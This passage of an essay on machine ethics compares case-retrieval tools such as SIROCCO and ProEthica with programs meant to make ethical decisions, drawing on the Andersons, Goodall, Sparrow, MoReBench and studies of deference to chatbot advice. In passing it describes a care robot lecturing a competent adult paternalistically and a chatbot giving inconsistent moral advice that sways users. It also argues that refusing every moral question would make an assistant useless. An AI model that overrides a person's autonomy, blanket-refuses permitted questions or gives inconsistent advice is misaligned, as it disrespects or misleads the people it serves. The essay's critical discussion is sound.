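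Rauch and Weber (2027), in *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction*, ran a larger test of retrieval, using 119 cases and treating the precedents that the Board had cited as the correct answers. ProEthica turns each component of a case into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, so a user can see whether two cases resemble each other in their principles, roles or actions. The structured methods recovered cited precedents at 3 to 8 times the random baseline and did better than embeddings of whole sections of the opinions.

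The practical meaning of that multiple depends on how many cases the system returns. Suppose the precedent it is looking for is one of the other 118 cases. A random list of ten would include that precedent about 8.5% of the time, so 3 to 8 times that rate would be about 25% to 68%. If the system returned only one case, the same multiples would give about 2.5% to 7%. The result shows that the components carry information about precedent, but it doesn't show that ProEthica retrieves better than SIROCCO, because the comparison was with section embeddings.

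In his doctoral dissertation, *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation*, Rauch (2026) also had people with engineering training evaluate ProEthica's analyses. They judged each of its five analytical views helpful. Citation scores cannot provide this evidence of usefulness, though people can find an analysis helpful without reaching a better decision with it.

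ProEthica still has two of SIROCCO's other limits. Rauch and Weber designed it to extend to medicine and law, but the version they demonstrated covers only engineering. A decided case is also easier to analyze than a new one. The text of Case 24-2 included the Board's questions, reasoning and conclusions as well as the facts, so the language model could draw on ethical analysis that experts had already done. An engineer with a new problem has only the facts, which are often incomplete.

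### The Board as the standard

Scoring a program on how well its citations match the Board's measures only how well it predicts the Board, whether coders or language models prepare the cases. Such predictions are useful because engineers who want to know how their profession would see a problem need to find the profession's precedents. But the Board can reason badly, and a program would still get full marks for matching its citations.

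In Case 90-5, for example, the Board set aside Case 82-2, the house inspection, on the ground that the owner and the attorney had no conflict of interest over the information. But the Board said it had decided Case 82-2 on the client's right to confidentiality, and Engineer A's client wanted confidentiality too. A much better distinction is that the house needed only minor repairs, while the apartment building's tenants were in immediate danger. The conclusion of Case 90-5 is easy to defend, but a program that learned the Board's stated reason would learn the wrong lesson about when confidentiality can be overridden.

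The code also changes. On its *Board of Ethical Review Cases* page, NSPE warns that opinions from before 1980 may no longer be valid because the code, the law and regulations have changed. Even II.1.a has changed. In Case 90-5, the Board described it as making protection of the public an engineer's primary obligation, but the text NSPE prints beneath the opinion contains only the duty to notify. A library that treats every past link as part of a principle's definition will mix applications of different rules unless someone marks which opinions are still valid.

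Some of the changes have been substantive. The society's code once prohibited engineers from bidding against each other on price, which the society argued would lead to dangerous work. In 1978 the US Supreme Court held that the ban violated antitrust law. The ruling did not settle whether the ban was ethically right, and a retrieval program could not have settled that either. The program would have scored well for suggesting the ban while the Board still cited it, and badly after the Board stopped.

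## Should machines support ethical decisions or make them?

SIROCCO can suggest the right provisions and precedents without answering the question that the Board faced. McLaren designed the program to gather the material and leave a person to work out the answer and defend it. Anderson and Anderson take the opposite view of what machine ethics is for. When introducing their 2011 collection, they count McLaren among the contributors who are uncomfortable with letting machines make ethical decisions themselves.

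### McLaren's reasons

McLaren avoided automating decisions because of what he called "the ill-defined nature of problem solving in ethics". In his work on SIROCCO, he located the difficulty in the gap between concrete facts and "open-textured" principles, whose terms are not fully defined in advance. The links that experts record between the two help a program find relevant material, but when two relevant provisions conflict, as in the apartment building case, the links do not determine which should prevail.

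In his 2005 symposium paper, McLaren proposed, as future work, an intelligent ethics tutor based on one of the two programs. A tutor suits his position because a student who is simply given the answer learns little. With SIROCCO, for example, a student might analyze the case of the suspicious drums, compare the provisions she had thought of with those the program retrieved, and explain why each suggested precedent does or does not apply. A poor suggestion could do harm if a machine acted on it, but it would still be of some use to a student, because distinguishing misleading precedents is part of the skill.

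Some reasons for leaving ethical decisions to people came from the limits of the programs of the time. Truth-Teller and SIROCCO needed people to turn stories into symbols, and Truth-Teller could not work out what would change if the facts were different. Language models can now do much of the first task and some of the second, as ProEthica shows.

The ill-defined nature of ethics is a different kind of reason, because it concerns the subject itself and would apply even to a far more capable program. But it also applies to people, so it cannot by itself show that people should decide. McLaren's position needs a further premise. One possibility is that people handle ill-defined problems better than machines do, which was plainly true in 2006 but could become false. Another is that people should make these decisions even if a machine would make them equally well, because someone has to answer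 for the result.

The second premise does not depend on the state of technology. If Engineer A follows a program's advice and keeps quiet about a dangerous building, the tenants can still hold him to account, and he can lose his license. If a program makes the decision alone, responsibility passes to the people who built or deployed it, who may never have heard of the building. That is a real drawback, but it has to be weighed against the harm from people's worse decisions if the machine turns out to be the better judge.

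### What the experiments leave open

McLaren's experiments cannot settle which premise is right, because neither program was built to make decisions. Ethicists graded Truth-Teller's comparisons, and SIROCCO's tests measured whether it could predict relevant principles and cases. Reaching a verdict takes much more than finding relevant material. In the apartment building case, a retrieval program would have scored perfectly by returning both precedents that the Board discussed, but they point in opposite directions, so the whole decision would still have to be made.

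To test a program's decision making, researchers would give it the facts of cases it had not seen and compare its verdicts with those of the Board or, preferably, of several independent panels. Retrieval results, good or poor, would not show whether the program could pass such a test.

The experiments also did not measure whether a lawyer or a coach would choose better after reading Truth-Teller's output, and the people who graded that output were not facing the dilemmas themselves. McLaren's evidence shows that programs can produce relevant ethical material, and studies of language models have begun to examine whether people use such material well.

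### The machine that acts on principles

The Andersons' aim is easiest to explain with a classification by the philosopher James Moor, which Anderson and Anderson summarize:

| Kind of machine | What makes it this kind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normative agent | It has a purpose, so people can judge how well it performs | A program that proves theorems |
| Ethical impact agent | Its work also affects people for good or ill | Robot camel jockeys in Qatar, which replaced enslaved boys |
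| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers constrained it to behave ethically, or at least to avoid behaving unethically | A cash machine programmed not to cheat the bank or its customers |
| Explicit ethical agent | It represents the situation and the possible actions, and uses an ethical theory to calculate the best one | A machine that does ethics as a computer plays chess |

Moor reserves the term "full ethical agent" for human decision makers, who have, or are at least thought to have, consciousness, intentions and free will. Truth-Teller and SIROCCO do not fit neatly into Moor's categories. They represent ethical considerations in more detail than a cash machine does, but they are not explicit ethical agents because they do not choose actions.

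Susan Leigh Anderson considers creating an explicit ethical agent the ultimate goal of machine ethics. She argues that people will accept a machine as ethical only if it can justify its behavior by citing a principle they find intuitively acceptable. The cash machine cannot do this, even if it handles transactions honestly. She also thinks a machine could follow a principle more consistently than the average person, who may get carried away by emotion.

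The Andersons' early programs show both the appeal of calculation and its limits. Their first, Jeremy, applied Bentham's utilitarianism. As Goodall describes it, the user estimates how intense each effect of an action would be, how long it would last and how probable it is, and the program multiplies the three. Adding up the results for everyone affected gives the action's score:

Score = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

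Anderson and Anderson's introduction describes a robot that could have benefited from ethical guidance. In a demonstration video, the robot asks a woman whether she has taken her medication, has her show the empty pillbox, and lectures her on the importance of taking her medication. Suppose the lecture would certainly annoy her for a day, at an intensity of −1, and has a 50% chance of sparing her three days of discomfort, at an intensity of 2. Multiplying intensity, days and probability for each effect and adding the results gives the lecture a score of (−1 × 1 × 1) + (2 × 3 × 0.5) = 2. Saying nothing scores 0, so the robot should lecture her.

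The editors think the robot behaved badly. Assuming the woman is a competent adult, they say its behavior is paternalistic and shows little respect for her autonomy. Jeremy counts a loss of autonomy only as far as it is unpleasant. The Andersons' later programs, including MedEthEx, weigh several duties instead of a single quantity. This helps with the pillbox case, but somebody still has to decide how seriously a lecture violates the woman's autonomy.

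Susan Leigh Anderson says that machines should not act autonomously in domains where the correct behavior is controversial, and she recommends starting with programs that advise people. One of her reasons is that an adviser can help people decide how to treat one another without anyone having to settle the machine's moral status. If a machine acts on its own principles, someone has to determine whether its own interests count. She and McLaren might well have approved of many of the same programs, although she sees the adviser as a stage on the way to a machine that acts.

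### Choices with nobody present

The most serious practical objection to McLaren's position is that some machines have to act before anyone can consult them. Autonomous machines are useful because they work without supervision, and Anderson and Anderson argue that people could not micromanage them without losing that benefit.

Goodall examines the problem for cars. US highway design guidance allows a driver 200 to 400 meters to perceive and react to an unusual situation at 100 km/h, which is about 7 to 14 seconds. The radar of the time looked about 9 seconds ahead, so a driver who waited for the car's alarm before taking over might have too little time. Drivers also may not be watching the road. In one test-track experiment with semi-autonomous vehicles, a quarter of the subjects read while the car drove itself. Goodall concludes that the vehicle would keep control in an emergency and so,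 by default, be responsible for the ethical decision.

His argument also applies to routine driving. Drivers constantly make choices such as crossing the center line to give a cyclist more room, which transfers some risk from the cyclist to oncoming traffic. Telling the car to obey the law is not enough, since a car that never crosses a double yellow line will wait behind a fallen branch until someone clears it. If the car were told to minimize damage and could not avoid hitting one of two motorcyclists, it would aim for the one wearing a helmet, who would probably be less badly hurt, and so penalize riders for protecting themselves.

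McLaren's best reply, though his article does not make it, is that people can make these decisions beforehand. Engineers, regulators and the public have years to discuss the two motorcyclists, and a program like SIROCCO could help them find comparable cases. They would do the ethical reasoning and choose a policy, and the car would carry it out, which would make it an implicit ethical agent in Moor's terms. The helmet example supports this reply, because the flaw in minimizing damage is easy to see in advance, but a car calculating damage in the last second would not detect it.

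The reply is less convincing for machines with more varied work. A committee can discuss the main kinds of collision, but it cannot foresee everything that might happen between a household robot and an elderly woman over several years. Its policy would have to include general instructions such as "respect her autonomy", and the robot would have to work out what that means in each situation. This is the gap between principle and fact that McLaren thought made ethics so difficult to compute. If he is right about the gap, his argument is a reason to keep such robots on narrow tasks or to keep a person available to help, but it does not show that they could do more varied work safely without ethical judgment.

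### Doubts about moral machines

Critics of machine ethics deny that a machine needs to reason about morality just because it can harm people. Autopilots can kill everyone on board, but their designers make them safe through testing, restricted operating conditions and pilots, rather than by teaching them moral theory. The same critics doubt the other usual reasons for building machines that reason about morality. Reliability may be enough to earn public trust. Researchers who want to understand ethics better can study a moral reasoning program without letting it make real decisions, as McLaren did. Consistency has little value if the machine follows a bad principle, because every copy will then make the same mistake.

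This criticism is right that anyone who wants to give moral discretion to a car or a robot should first explain why ordinary safety engineering is insufficient. But it works best for machines whose dangerous behavior engineers can list. They can't do this for a general assistant that answers questions about a dying parent or a dishonest employer, and refusing every question with a moral side would make the assistant nearly useless.

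Robert Sparrow makes a deeper objection in *Why machines cannot be moral*. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he gives two reasons for thinking that the project misunderstands ethics. The first is that an ethical dilemma is a problem for a particular person, not simply for anyone in the same situation. Terry, the baseball coach, can take advice about the overage player, but he cannot hand the decision to someone wiser as he could hand over a tax return. The second reason is that the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. "You should forgive your father" carries more weight from someone who has had much to forgive. Sparrow concludes that machines could at best provide "a shallow simulacrum of ethics".

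If Sparrow is right, the problem affects machines that give advice as well as those that act autonomously, because a machine has no life history to give its advice authority. SIROCCO largely avoids this problem because it passes on the opinions of licensed engineers, and whatever authority its output has comes from them. A program that composed its own moral advice would be much more vulnerable to Sparrow's objection.

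Sparrow's argument is less effective against Goodall's car, because a pedestrian only needs the car to stop, not to speak with moral authority. Sparrow gives reasons not to apply words such as "wise" or "remorseful" to machines, and not to treat their advice as a friend's. These reasons don't settle how a machine should behave when it must choose between actions.

### Language models in both roles

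Language models now give moral advice in ordinary prose and also act as agents. *MoReBench* (2025) tests them in both roles. Its 1,000 scenarios come with more than 23,000 expert-written criteria for what good reasoning should include or avoid, whereas many benchmarks check only the final verdict.

In one scenario, students at a chess academy use an AI system that analyzes moves. Some of the best players rely on it almost exclusively, and their coaches fear that they are no longer learning to think under pressure. Students in the evening classes get little or no access because there are too few headsets. Families are complaining of unfair advantages, and the director wants to protect a reputation for advanced training. A model that only recommended sharing the headsets would not have addressed the coaches' worry, since wider access could increase dependence on the system.

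The benchmark's results suggest that moral reasoning is a partly separate ability. Neither a model's size nor its scores in mathematics, coding and science reliably predicted how well it did. This is some evidence against the view that good moral judgment comes automatically with general capability, though the models tested in 2025 are now well behind the best.

A low score can also result from the scoring criteria rather than poor reasoning. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compares two sets of criteria for the same dilemmas to find items that appear in only one set. It treats two criteria as equivalent when they overlap in the feature they look for, the context, the reason, the purpose and what is at stake. For an employee whose company is dumping waste illegally, "seek help from outside the company" and "report to a regulator or the press" count as the same. In a case of market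 manipulation, however, only one set gives credit for saying that whistleblowing may lead to stronger laws, a point that a thoughtful answer could easily omit. Scoring SIROCCO by the Board's citations has the same drawback, because a sound analysis could leave out something the Board cited.

Even if a model reasoned well, the person it advises might still decide badly. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked the chatbot whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers sometimes supported the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it. They then showed each participant one of the two answers. Participants' judgments moved toward the advice they read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and most said they would have judged the same way without it. Because the two groups received opposite advice about the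 same dilemma, the advice cannot have improved the judgment of both.

The chatbot in that experiment is long obsolete. Newer models may be more consistent, but that would not make their users less impressionable, and better prose may make them more so. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion, Mondal, Tandon and colleagues had people compare a later model's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* ethics column. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. These ratings don't measure whether the advice helps people, but people are likely to defer to an adviser they rate that highly.

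Support can therefore turn into decision-making without anyone intending it, and how easily this happens probably depends on the form of the support. Goodall describes a US Army-funded model called the Metric of Evil, which its developers meant first as a support tool for commanders and eventually for use in robots. It adds up the "evil" of each consequence of two actions and reports which action is more ethical, but gives no evidence for its conclusion. A commander under pressure can accept or ignore the answer, but has little basis for questioning it. Truth-Teller's text about Victor and Terry gives arguments on both sides and no verdict, so it leaves much more for the reader to do. This makes passive agreement harder, though whether it produces better decisions is untested.

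### Cases as a guide for the machine itself

Researchers have also proposed using cases to guide a model's own behavior. Feng, Chen, Cheong and colleagues (2023) describe one way to do this in *Case Repositories*. They start with real questions that people might ask an AI system in a particular field. Experts in the field then identify the dimensions that would change the right response, much like the factors in Strong's procedure. A language model generates variations of the questions along those dimensions, and members of the public judge and improve the resulting cases. The finished collection can serve as precedent for how a model should respond.

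For a question about whether to report an unsafe building, the dimensions might include how immediate the danger is and whether the person asking has promised confidentiality. By varying them, the researchers could learn when people want the model to stop explaining the options and urge the person to call the authorities. An abstract instruction to "be helpful and avoid harm" would not specify when to make that change.

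Precedents constrain a model most when a new question closely resembles a settled one. When two precedents point in different directions, the model has to judge which resemblance matters more, as the Board did with confidentiality and safety. Adding cases reduces the number of questions that require this judgment but does not eliminate them, and a model talking to millions of people will encounter many. SIROCCO leaves the judgment to an engineer. A model that answers from a case repository makes it alone, usually in a few seconds, even though people decided every case in the repository.
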